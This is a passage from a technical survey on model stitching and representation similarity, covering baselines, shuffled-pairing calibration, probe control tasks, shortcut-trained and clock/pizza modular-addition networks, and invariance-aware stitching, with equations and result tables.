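Swapping the variable $a$ alone exposes the difference. Suppose the receiver is adding 3 and 4, and we replace $a$ with its value from another input. If the other input is 5 and 1, the output should become 5 + 4 = 9. If it is 1 and 5, the output should become 1 + 4 = 5. The sender's activation is 6 in both cases, so no map of any kind could produce the right $a$ from it both times. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues does not apply, because this sender gives different inputs the same activation.

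The researcher has to choose $a$ specifically. In many of his experiments, Grant treated all the information that affects behaviour as a single variable, and these two networks match perfectly on that version of the test. Rotating the receiver's activation by 45 degrees puts the sum in one coordinate (up to scale) and the difference $a - b$ in the other. The later layers use only the sum, so swapping that coordinate with the sender's $c$ gives the right output in every direction. A better test needs a hypothesis about the intermediate variables, which a researcher who has already analysed the small network should have.

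The swap test also needs a restricted map. If the sender keeps an unused copy of $b$, so that its activation is $(c, b)$, an invertible linear map can compute $a$ as $c - b$. When $a is replaced and the result is mapped back, the inverse adds the new $a$ to $b$, and the sender outputs the right sum. The sender would therefore pass every swap of $a$ or $b$, even though the map does the arithmetic. A scaled rotation cannot do this, because a swap would change the sender's output by the full change in $a$ only if the swapped coordinate were $c$ itself, which also changes with $b$.

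### What tight families wrongly reject

Stitches from a tight family can also fail between networks that compute the same thing. Suppose one network's activations are twice as large as another's, and its next layer has weights half as large. The two are equivalent, but a strictly orthogonal stitch would give the receiver activations of the wrong size. The scale factor in Grant's method corrects this, but not cases where only some features are larger. For example, in a network with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, doubling the weights into any single neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged.

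A difference in width creates a further problem, because features whose directions overlap in a narrow layer may have room to separate in a wider one. Suppose there are three features, only one of which is active at a time. A layer of width 2 could represent them by directions 120 degrees apart, and a layer of width 3 by three perpendicular directions. At strength 1, each feature is at distance 1 from zero in both layers. But any two features are $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ apart in the narrow layer and $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart in the wide one, so no distance-preserving stitch can match them, even with a change of scale.

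An affine stitch cannot match them at every strength either. It must send zero to zero, which makes its constant term zero. The three unit vectors in the narrow layer add up to zero, so their images must as well, but three perpendicular unit vectors do not. A very small neural network succeeds. If $w_1, w_2, w_3$ are the unit vectors in the narrow layer, the stitch

$$S(h) = \big(\max(0,\ h\cdot w_1),\ \max(0,\ h\cdot w_2),\ \max(0,\ h\cdot w_3)\big)$$

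gives $s$ for the active feature and zero for the other two, whose dot products are $-s/2$.

Here the two layers represent the same features, but only the least restricted family of stitches in the table leads to that conclusion. When a more restricted stitch fails between a small network and a large one, the cause may therefore be only how each network fits its features into the dimensions it has. Trying several families and reporting the most restricted one that works is more informative than choosing one in advance.

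## Baselines that measure what the stitch itself contributes

No matter how restricted the stitch is, a researcher needs to know how well it would perform between networks with nothing relevant in common. Baselines estimate this by keeping the stitch's form and training the same while changing something else, such as the sender, the pairing of the activations or the correct answers.

### Untrained networks

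The simplest baseline replaces the trained sender with a randomly initialized network of the same architecture. If the stitched network still works, the stitch and the receiver can solve the task from almost any activations, so success with a trained sender means little.

Bansal and colleagues used this baseline to check that their stitches were not learning the task themselves. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the penalty was high at late layers but low at the first few. Hernandez and colleagues made an untrained version of each of their small ResNets and used these as senders and as receivers. Accuracy was low for most pairs of layers. The exceptions were stitched networks with only a few random layers, either at the start or at the end. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a stitch can easily undo the effect of so few random layers.

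At the very first layer, a linear stitch can undo the random weights exactly. The usual ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 begins with a convolution that turns each 3×3 patch of pixels, with three colour values per pixel, into 64 channels. With random weights, the 27 pixel values become 64 random weighted sums, from which a linear map can almost always recover all 27. The receiver's own first convolution also computes weighted sums of those 27 values, so a linear stitch placed straight after the random convolution can reproduce it. (The next steps rescale the channels and set negative values to zero, which makes the match approximate.)

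This requires at least 27 channels. A quarter-width ResNet-18 has only 16, so a narrow untrained sender might fail where a wide one succeeds. The untrained sender should therefore have the same width as the trained sender it replaces.

Bansal and colleagues found that the early layers of trained and untrained networks are also similar under CKA, and concluded that early layers behave much like random ones. But the untrained layers may stitch well because they lose little information. Either way, a low penalty at an early layer is weak evidence of what the sender learned in training.

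The untrained-sender baseline is easy to beat at later layers. A deep untrained network mixes the classes together, so its activations are poor input for any receiver. A trained network usually separates the classes, and it can pass for that reason even if it relies on different features from the receiver. The networks that classified by added pixels passed this way, and so did clustered noise with no sender at all. An untrained sender's failure therefore rules out only stitches powerful enough to work with almost any input.

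A sender trained on random labels is a somewhat fairer comparison, since it has seen the same images for just as long. When Bansal and colleagues randomised all the training labels, even the first half of the sender stitched worse than usual. This suggests that ordinary senders' success at those layers depends on more than exposure to the images.

An untrained language model may be a stronger baseline than an untrained image classifier. Its residual stream starts from the embedding of the current token, so a stitch can often recover the token's identity and output something close to the receiver's average activation for that token. A stitch from a trained small model should clearly outperform this baseline before anyone attributes its success to the small model's training.

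### Self-stitches

Mai and colleagues faced a different problem. They trained their stitches on labelled satellite images, while the vision models stayed frozen as their developers had trained them, on large and varied collections of images. A stitched network could therefore improve simply because the stitch had adapted to the task. As a baseline, they inserted the same kind of stitch into the sender alone and into the receiver alone, at the same layer and with the same training. (Balogh and Jelasity used self-stitches for another purpose, to check whether a measure recognises a layer as itself.)

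The table gives the percentage of satellite images classified correctly. CLIP is a third vision model, trained to match images with captions. With no stitch, a linear classifier on each model's features scored 46.7% for DINOv2, 53.5% for SigLIP2 and 46.4% for CLIP.

| Sender into receiver | Layer 6 | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 into itself | 41.5 | 59.7 | 68.2 | 69.9 |
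| SigLIP2 into itself | 50.5 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| CLIP into itself | 48.5 | 63.1 | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| DINOv2 into SigLIP2 | 59.8 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 into DINOv2 | 53.8 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| CLIP into SigLIP2 | 48.3 | 68.9 | 65.4 | 62.9 |
| SigLIP2 into CLIP | 59.8 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 71.9 |

At layer 22, the stitch from SigLIP2 into DINOv2 scored 25.5 points more than DINOv2 with no stitch. The baseline, DINOv2 stitched to itself, gained 23.2 points, so only 2.3 points of the improvement are attributable to SigLIP2.

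A difference of 2.3 points is small for a test set of 1,612 images. Mai and colleagues report that the stitched network was right on 163 images that self-stitched DINOv2 got wrong, and the reverse was true for 126. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. The overall pattern is more convincing than this one comparison, because stitches between DINOv2 and SigLIP2 beat both self-stitches at every position in the table. They did so on most other datasets too, though on aircraft photographs one stitch fell 0.5 points short at layer 14 and another fell 0.2 points short at layer 22.

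The self-stitch baseline is too low at layer 6, because DINOv2 and SigLIP2 both did worse with a self-stitch than with no stitch. A stitch that passed the activations on unchanged would have lost nothing, so the training must have missed a better solution or overfitted. A fairer baseline is the best score that either model reached alone, with or without a stitch. Compared with that baseline, stitching SigLIP2 into DINOv2 gained only 0.3 points at layer 6.

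Mai and colleagues infer that a stitched network which matches its self-stitches shows genuine compatibility, and that one which beats them combines the strengths of both models. Their results support the narrower claim that the stitch's capacity cannot explain the whole improvement. But beating the baseline is odd evidence of similarity. As Mai and colleagues note, a stitch that perfectly reproduced the receiver's activations would only equal the receiver's self-stitch. A stitched network can do better only if the sender supplies something that the receiver's own early layers do not.

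A stitch that beats the receiver's self-stitch need not reflect a shared feature. Smith and colleagues' shape network did slightly better with the colour network as sender than when stitched to itself, even though the two networks were built to differ.

The results for CLIP suggest that the comparison depends heavily on how good the sender is. At layer 22, CLIP into SigLIP2 scored 6 points below SigLIP2's self-stitch, while SigLIP2 into CLIP scored 11 points above CLIP's self-stitch. Mai and colleagues suggest that a weak sender discards information that the receiver cannot recover. If so, CLIP seems to discard it after layer 14, because at that layer CLIP into SigLIP2 still scored higher than both self-stitches. A stitch could fail for this reason even if the two models represent the information they both keep in the same way.

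All of these models have the same width. With unequal widths, the three stitches have different shapes, as in this table for Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m. A matrix of rank $r$ has $r(\text{rows} + \text{columns} - r)$ free parameters.

| Affine stitch | Shape of $P$ | Highest rank | Free parameters in $P$ | Free parameters at rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70m into itself | 512 × 512 | 512 | 262,144 | 196,608 |
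| 70m into 160m | 512 × 768 | 512 | 393,216 | 262,144 |
| 160m into itself | 768 × 768 | 768 | 589,824 | 327,680 |

Without a correction, the receiver's self-stitch has 50% more parameters than the stitch under test and can pass on 256 more dimensions. The simplest correction is to cap the self-stitch's rank at 512 by writing $P$ as the product of a 768 × 512 matrix and a 512 × 768 matrix. Both stitches into Pythia-160m then lose at least 256 dimensions, and any remaining difference in penalty is more likely to come from the sender.

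The cap does not equalise the parameter counts. The receiver's self-stitch would need a rank of about 325 to do that, so no single cap matches both rank and parameter count. A researcher could compare all three stitches at several ranks, such as 64, 128 and 256. If the stitch between the two models falls short by a similar amount each time, its size is probably not the reason.

Self-stitches are informative mainly with task-loss matching. With direct matching and no cap on rank, the best stitch from a layer to itself is the identity map, which has zero penalty.

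### Shuffled pairings

Another baseline keeps both trained networks, but the researcher pairs the sender's activation on one input with the receiver's activation on a different input, chosen at random, and computes the similarity again. Any similarity that remains is due to chance.

Chance similarity can be surprisingly large in wide networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, considered two unrelated sets of activations, each with independent coordinates of variance 1. If $\tilde C$ is the matrix of covariances between them, estimated from $n$ inputs, then

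$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde C\rVert_F^2 = \frac{d_A d_B}{n-1}.$$

The true covariances are all zero, but each estimate from $n$ inputs has a variance of $1/(n-1)$. The sum of the squares of all $d_A d_B$ estimates, which is the numerator of CKA up to a constant factor, therefore averages $d_A d_B/(n-1)$. With widths of 512 and 768 and 2,000 inputs, two unrelated networks of this kind would have a CKA of about 0.24. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their CKA by chance is usually lower, but it still rises with width.

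Width also inflates CKA between related networks. Gröger and colleagues proved that, in an example where the true CKA can be set to any value below 1, the estimate approaches 1 as width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed. They also compared vision models that differed only in width, on the same 1,024 images, and found that the score required to exceed chance rose with the combined width (correlation 0.88).

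Depth has a similar effect if a researcher searches for the best-matching pair of layers. Comparing every layer of one network with every layer of another gives $M = L_A L_B$ scores, where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the numbers of layers. Even if the networks are unrelated, the highest score tends to exceed the average by up to an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. This matters for stitching because Chen and colleagues chose which layer of the large model to stitch by its correlation with the small model's layer.

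To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues calibrate the score:

1. Compute the similarity $s$ with the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle one network's inputs at least 200 times and compute the similarity each time.
3. Put all the scores, including $s$, in order and take the 95th percentile as the threshold $\tau$.
4. Report $\max\big(0,\ (s-\tau)/(1-\tau)\big)$, which is 0 at or below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match.

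If the reported figure is the best score over many pairs of layers, the baseline must repeat the whole search for each shuffle of the inputs, using the same shuffled order for all layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result would not remove the inflation caused by the search.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the proposal that networks represent the world in more similar ways as they become more capable. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on images and their captions. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after, and the correlation fell further for most other measures of overall geometry. For measures of whether two models agree on each input's nearest neighbours, the correlation barely changed (from 0.85 to 0.84 for the main one).

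Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the distances between them. The calibration removed much of the apparent trend with scale, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both kinds of measure.

The same idea applies to direct matching, where the chance level is easy to calculate. Let $R^2$ be the share of the receiver's variance that the best affine stitch explains on the data used to fit it. Averaged over all shuffles,

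$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{d_A}{n-1},$$

provided that the sender's activations vary in all $d_A$ dimensions and $n$ is greater than $d_A$. After subtracting the mean, one coordinate of the receiver's activations over $n$ inputs is a vector in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. The stitch can match the part of this vector that lies in the $d_A$-dimensional space spanned by the sender's coordinates. Shuffling removes any special relation between the two, so on average that part has a fraction $d_A/(n-1)$ of the squared length.

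A sender of width 512 fitted on 2,000 samples would thus explain about 26% of the variance by chance. With a million samples, the figure falls to 0.05%. The figure depends on the sender's width but not the receiver's, so reversing the stitch changes it. With 2,000 samples, a sender of width 768 would explain 38% by chance, and Gemma-2 9B, with a width of 3,584, could fit any receiver perfectly. A wide sender can therefore seem to predict a narrow receiver better than the reverse because it has more coordinates to fit with.

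Testing on held-out data removes this error, because a stitch fitted to unrelated activations does not predict new ones. It doesn't remove the capacity confound, because a stitch that sorts inputs into classes works just as well on new inputs, and so does the stitch in the addition example. Beating a shuffled pairing is also a low standard, because two networks that receive the same text nearly always have activations that are related in some way.

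Gröger and colleagues warn that the shuffle must respect any grouping in the data, which matters for language models because the tokens of one text are not independent samples. Extreme values at a few tokens account for most of the variance at the middle layer of Pythia-160M. If those tokens tend to come at the start of a text, a stitch could explain most of the variance just by detecting the start. Shuffling only among tokens at the same position would reveal this, because the shuffled stitch would also do well, whereas shuffling all the tokens freely would hide it by putting the chance level near zero.

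*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a control of this kind for probes that predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions worked more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled only within each position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. The average margin was 0.26 to 0.28 for the two models tested, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

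### Control tasks

Shuffled activations are a suitable baseline for stitches trained by direct matching, but stitches trained on task loss need a baseline that changes the labels. Research on probes offers a model for such a baseline. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe shows what a representation contains or only what the probe can learn. Their main example was labelling each word's part of speech using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and used that label wherever the word appeared. These assignments are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label.

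They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have learned nearly any labelling. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0 and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a common way of restraining a network during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

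The control task also showed that comparing accuracy with an untrained network's can understate what a trained layer has learned. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained version of the network, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang explain that the untrained network makes it easier to identify each word, which is a useful clue to its part of speech. A trained sender that barely beats an untrained one in a stitch could likewise be succeeding in a different way from the untrained one.

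A control task for stitching would keep both networks and the form of the stitch, but train the stitch on random answers. If the real task is to choose "is" or "are" after a subject, the control assigns one of the two verbs to each noun at random, regardless of whether the noun is singular or plural. If the stitched network learns these assignments as well as it learned the real rule, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the sender. The frozen receiver helps produce the answers, so the control measures what the stitch and receiver can learn together.

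For a narrow task, the control might well succeed. If each noun has roughly one activation, an affine stitch from a sender of width 512 can usually fit any assignment of two verbs to as many as 513 nouns. With 300 nouns, a perfect score on the real task would therefore not be evidence of a shared representation of number. Capping the stitch's rank would not help, because choosing between two verbs takes only one dimension. Better options are to use thousands of nouns or to test on nouns held out of training, whose random assignments cannot be predicted from the training nouns.

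A control for ordinary text could assign each token in the vocabulary a random successor. An affine stitch cannot place 50,000 token centres independently, so it should do much worse on this control than on real text. It might still learn the successors of the most common tokens, and the control would measure how well it does so.

What a control measures depends on how its labels are randomised. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes with the same capacity and training budget as the real ones, but gave each input sequence the labels of another. Over ten shuffles and three trained models, the controls stayed at the level expected from position alone, while most of the real probes were nearly perfect. Labels from an unrelated sequence contain nothing that a probe of any size could learn and apply to new data, so this control detects overfitting and data leaks. Hewitt and Liang's control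 keeps a fixed rule for each word, which a powerful enough probe can learn, so it is a better model for a control that measures a stitch's capacity.

Selectivity can also mislead, because it may depend on the sender's activations as well as the stitch's capacity. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper's explanation is that a representation may contain information that helps predict even random labels. If a sender's activations clearly identify each word, they make the control task easier, and the higher control score is wrongly attributed to the stitch. Selectivity may therefore differ between two layers of the same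 sender even if the stitch has the same capacity at both. Running the control with an untrained sender as well would help separate the sender's effect from the stitch's.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure that does not require tuning the probe for selectivity. The measure is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe or learn the probe. A probe that needs many examples to reach high accuracy therefore scores worse than one that needs few. One could score a stitch the same way by training it on successively larger samples and adding up its loss on each new batch, measured before it trains on that batch. A stitch that only has to change coordinates between similar networks should need fewer examples than one that has to memorise a separate answer for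 each word.

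## Testing a stitch on networks known to differ

Controls that use untrained senders, self-stitches or random labels all measure what a stitch can do by itself. They don't cover the case that should worry someone comparing a small network with a large one, where both have learned the task well but in different ways. Testing how a stitch behaves in that case requires known-different controls, which are pairs of networks built to solve a task by different means.

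A high stitching score is evidence of a shared mechanism only if pairs of networks that share a mechanism score higher than pairs that do not. The evidence is stronger when the gap between the two groups' scores is larger. Similarly, a doctor learns little from a positive test result if most healthy people also test positive.

### Controlling what a network learns

The usual way to make such pairs is to control which cue each network can use. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) added a coloured dot to each training image. The dot's colour always revealed the class for some networks, did so 75% of the time for others, and was random for the rest. The researchers then tested all the networks on images with random dots. Networks that had learned to use the dot lost accuracy, and the researchers dropped any group that did not stand out clearly from the others. This check matters because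 a network may not learn to use a shortcut even when one is available. For text classifiers such as BERT, they started each sentence with a special token that revealed the label.

An ordinary network and an adversarially trained one make another kind of pair. Throughout adversarial training, the researcher alters images to fool the network and trains it to answer correctly anyway. Athanasiadis and colleagues used an equal mix of ordinary and altered images, and changed each pixel value in the altered ones by at most 8 steps out of 255. The resulting "robust" network resists alterations that fool an ordinary one, so the two must respond to different things in an altered image. It is harder to say how they differ on ordinary photographs, so they are a weaker control than a pair with a known shortcut.

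### What ReSi tests

The dots belong to one of the six tests in *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity measures. Two of the tests are based on the networks' outputs. If two networks give different outputs, a good measure should rate their representations as less similar. In the other four, the researchers establish the correct answer by design. For most of these, they train groups of networks in different ways and require the measure to rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

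The table gives results for the shortcut test. A score of 1 means a measure rated every same-group pair as more similar than every pair from different groups. With three groups of five networks, a random ranking would score about 0.29.

| Measure | Graph network | BERT on film reviews | ResNet-18 on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Best rotation (orthogonal Procrustes) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
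| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Most measures did very well on images, probably because the test images had random dots. A network that uses the dot groups images by colour, while one that doesn't groups them by object. When Smith and colleagues stitched their colour network into their shape network, colour and digit always agreed, so both ways of grouping gave the same groups. Data with conflicting cues therefore make a difference between networks much easier to detect.

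The results for BERT are less encouraging. None of the 24 measures scored above 0.64, and CKA, which ranked first on language tests overall, was not far above chance. A measure that separates image networks may fail on language models, even when the difference is as obvious as a token that leaks the answer.

*ReSi* does not test stitching. Its closest measure is linear regression, which is direct matching and does not run the receiver's later layers. Klabunde and colleagues also took nearly all activations from the last hidden layer, because it was the only layer where they could confirm from a network's predictions that it used the shortcut. A stitch at that depth would be uninformative, for the reason given earlier. They compared only networks of the same architecture, so the results do not cover unequal widths.

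### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks whose algorithms researchers have worked out offer more exact controls. The best-known examples perform modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 59 and described two algorithms the networks learned.

Both algorithms first place each number on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. To do this, the network has to multiply coordinates of the two points. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies in the direction of 15°, and doubles that angle to get 30°. This needs only absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. It fails for opposite numbers,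 such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. Networks handle these cases by using several circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each.

If a circle has frequency $f$ and $w = 2\pi f/59$, the two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

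Only the pizza score depends on the distance between the two inputs. In a network with constant attention (one that attends equally to both inputs), the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores from each of three circles, and the clock formula explained 75%. Zhong and colleagues also compared how the output changed in response to small changes in each input. The two responses were 99% similar in this network, but only 33% similar in a network with ordinary attention, which they classed as a clock.

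Width affects which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues varied the width from 32 to 512, along with how much the network could use attention. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock algorithm instead of the pizza algorithm. Two networks of different widths may therefore learn different algorithms even when trained the same way, so a researcher has to sort them by what they learned rather than by how they were trained.

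Researchers disagree about whether the clock and pizza algorithms are really different. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined networks of both kinds, including two published by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency and examined the shape of each group's activations over all inputs. In both kinds of network the shape was a flat disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two directions. The pizza algorithm should produce a disc, whereas the clock algorithm should produce a circle. They conclude that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues that both carry out one abstract algorithm, despite lower-level differences.

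However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves found a large average difference between the two kinds of network on the older measure of how the output responds to each input, though some individual networks could not be told apart. The same pair could therefore count as matching or different, depending on how much detail the researcher includes in "mechanism". For a calibration, the researcher has to state that level of detail before running the stitch.

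### A better pair for stitching

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied two simpler networks that differ in a more definite way. One adds the embeddings of the two inputs before its first layer, and the other places them side by side. Let $\theta_a = 2\pi f a/59$ and define $\theta_b$ in the same way. At frequency $f$, the first layers of the two networks carry, up to a linear map,

$$d = (\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b) \quad\text{and}\quad t = (\cos\theta_a,\ \sin\theta_a,\ \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_b).$$

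The values of $d$ fill a disc, and those of $t$ form a torus, the surface of a ring. The torus network keeps the two inputs separate, while the disc network has already mixed them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a linear projection of the torus. A linear stitch from the torus network into the disc network can therefore match the receiver exactly by adding coordinates.

In the other direction, no linear stitch can recover the separate inputs. Direct matching gives $(d/2,\ d/2)$, which explains half of the receiver's variance, as in the earlier addition example. But the stitched network may still give the right answers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the later layers approximate the map

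$$\big((u_1, u_2),\ (v_1, v_2)\big) \mapsto (u_1v_1 - u_2v_2,\ u_1v_2 + u_2v_1),$$

which adds the two angles. Applied to $(d/2,\ d/2)$, it gives

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\Big)\,\big(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b)\big).$$

The angle is correct, and only the length has shrunk. Because 59 is odd, the length never reaches zero, so an ideal receiver would still choose the right answer for every input. Accuracy could then be perfect in both directions, although only one of the networks keeps the inputs apart. A trained receiver only approximates the ideal one and may fail when the activations are very short, so this would need to be tested by experiment.

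Two networks meant to match can also use the same algorithm with different frequencies, and they could then score below a pair with different algorithms. Over all inputs, a cosine of one frequency is uncorrelated with a cosine of another, so direct matching between first layers with no frequencies in common would explain nothing. If the stitch instead fed the sender's frequency $f$ into the part of the receiver built for frequency $g$, the receiver would output the number $c$ for which $gc = f(a+b)$ modulo 59, which is usually wrong. The researcher could avoid this by picking networks whose frequencies coincide, or by giving them all the same circles before training.

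### Training the stitch on inputs the sender cannot tell apart

Known-different pairs can also be used to test improvements to stitching. Athanasiadis and colleagues trace the trouble with ordinary stitching to what each network ignores. Two networks may both recognise cats, but one of them may ignore everything in the picture except a coloured pixel. An ordinary stitch never encounters this difference, because it trains only on images in which the pixel and the cat appear together. Their invariance-aware stitching exposes the difference in four steps:

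1. For each training image $x$, start from random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender responds to it almost as it does to $x$. The result is a new image $x'$ for which
$$\frac{\lVert A_{\le i}(x') - A_{\le i}(x)\rVert}{\lVert A_{\le i}(x)\rVert}$$
is very small. Athanasiadis and colleagues took 200 gradient steps per image.
2. Train the stitch on the new images, with the receiver's own response to $x'$ as the target. If the target is the receiver's output, the objective is
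$$\min_S\ \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n \ell\Big(B_{>j}\big(S(A_{\le i}(x'_k))\big),\ B(x'_k)\Big).$$
3. Run the stitched network on real test images.
4. Measure how well its predictions agree with those of the intact receiver.

Suppose the sender uses only the coloured pixel. An image $x'$ made from a cat photograph $x$ then needs the right pixel, but the rest can remain noise. A receiver trained on ordinary photographs does not recognise a cat in $x'$, so the stitch learns to map the sender's "cat" activation to the activation that noise produces in the receiver. On a real cat photograph, the stitched network's output then differs from the receiver's. If both networks rely on the same features, the receiver responds to $x'$ much as it does to $x$, and the stitch learns the same map as it would from real photographs.

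The targets must come from the receiver. They can be its outputs, its activations at the stitch (direct matching) or its activations at all later layers (functional latent alignment). If the target were instead the correct label of $x$, such as "cat", the stitch would learn to produce that label however the receiver responded to the noise. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a stitch on the correct labels as a check. It performed about as well as ordinary stitching, so the generated images had kept the class information that the sender uses.

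To measure agreement, they compared the full class probabilities and not just the top answer. If the receiver gives probabilities $q$ and the stitched network gives $p$, the agreement on one image is

$$\frac{p\cdot q}{\max(p\cdot p,\ q\cdot q)}.$$

With two classes, $q = (0.8,\ 0.2)$ and $p = (0.6,\ 0.4)$ give $0.56/0.68 \approx 0.82$. Identical probabilities give 1.

### Results on shortcuts and robust networks

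Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same receiver, a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. The senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from another random start, a network that had learned its features without labels, and a network that relied on coloured pixels. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiver in deep layers. With the new method, agreement declined with depth more steeply for each successive sender in that list, and for the pixel network it quickly fell to chance. This is the expected order, and it is good evidence that the method detects a difference that ordinary stitching misses.

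Ordinary stitches can also use pixel patterns that neither network has learned. To test whether the new method prevents this, Athanasiadis and colleagues used a sender trained on ten ImageNet classes and a receiver trained on CIFAR-10, and added class-dependent pixels only for the stitching. When they swapped the pixels between classes, agreement dropped clearly with ordinary stitching, but the drop was often close to zero with the new method. In some architectures, the version of the new method that used the receiver's outputs as targets still relied on the pixels, though less than ordinary stitching did.

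Balogh and Jelasity had earlier stitched robust and ordinary networks together successfully and judged them similar. Athanasiadis and colleagues mostly got the same impression from ordinary stitching, but the new method, invariance-aware stitching, showed lower agreement between robust and ordinary networks and the highest agreement between two robust ones.

A low score is harder to interpret for two ordinary networks. The generated images start as noise, and earlier work cited by Athanasiadis and colleagues found that ordinary networks differ in what they ignore. Two networks might therefore use the same features in photographs but respond differently to the generated images. The lower agreement between ordinary networks could reflect a real difference in mechanism or only these different responses. Settling this would require pairs known to share a mechanism, and two networks trained with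 the same recipe are only presumed to share one.

In the June 2026 version, Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the tests on another convolutional network and two vision transformers, and on larger images from 100 ImageNet classes. The main conclusions held, but one check failed. When they stitched the larger transformer into itself with the receiver's outputs as targets, training did not find the identity map. They note that they had no independent standard of true similarity against which to judge the scores, and that they studied only image classifiers.

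This test would be harder to run on language models because text is a sequence of separate tokens, so a researcher cannot nudge it gradually towards a target activation as they can with pixels. Adjusting the token embeddings instead would not work, because both models must receive the same input and an embedding of width 512 does not fit a model of width 768. The researcher would have to search for actual token sequences, and if the stitch runs at every token, the sender's activations must match at every position. It might be easier to search a large corpus for real texts that the small model represents almost identically, then check whether the large model does too, but such texts may be rare except at late layers.

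### A calibration at two widths

When comparing a small network with a large one, the controls should have the same two widths. The researcher chooses two mechanisms for the same task, X and Y, such as reading a shortcut and ignoring it, and trains several networks with each mechanism at each width. The researcher checks how these networks behave on data where X and Y give different answers, then stitches every small network into every large one.

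Performance needs a common scale. Let recovery be the stitched network's accuracy above chance, as a percentage of the receiver's accuracy above chance, and write $r_{XY}$ for the average recovery when the sender uses X and the receiver uses Y. The result of the calibration is the gap

$$\frac{r_{XX} + r_{YY}}{2} - \frac{r_{XY} + r_{YX}}{2}.$$

All four combinations are necessary because Y-networks might be poor senders or fussy receivers whatever they are paired with. Each mechanism appears once as sender and once as receiver on both sides of the minus sign, so such effects cancel if they simply add up. (They may not add up close to 100%, where there is no room for a better score.)

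All pairs should get the same family of stitch, layers, objective and amount of training. Since the widths are also the same across pairs, a stitch between matching networks has exactly as many parameters as a stitch between different ones. Stitch size can still raise both scores, but it cannot by itself produce a gap between them. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that training the stitch makes results unstable, so each stitch needs several random starts.

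The researcher should run the whole set in both directions. A wide sender may have room to keep information it does not use, so pairs of networks that differ could score highly from large to small but not from small to large. The torus and disc networks show that direction can matter even at equal width. The researcher should also test on new data of the same kind as the training data, and on shifted data where X and Y disagree. A stitch that does well on the first but poorly on the second has probably relied on cues that happened to agree.

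A gap in averages says little without the spread around it. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, express the separation between groups as

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{same}} - \mu_{\text{different}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\sigma^2_{\text{same}} + \sigma^2_{\text{different}}\big)}},$$

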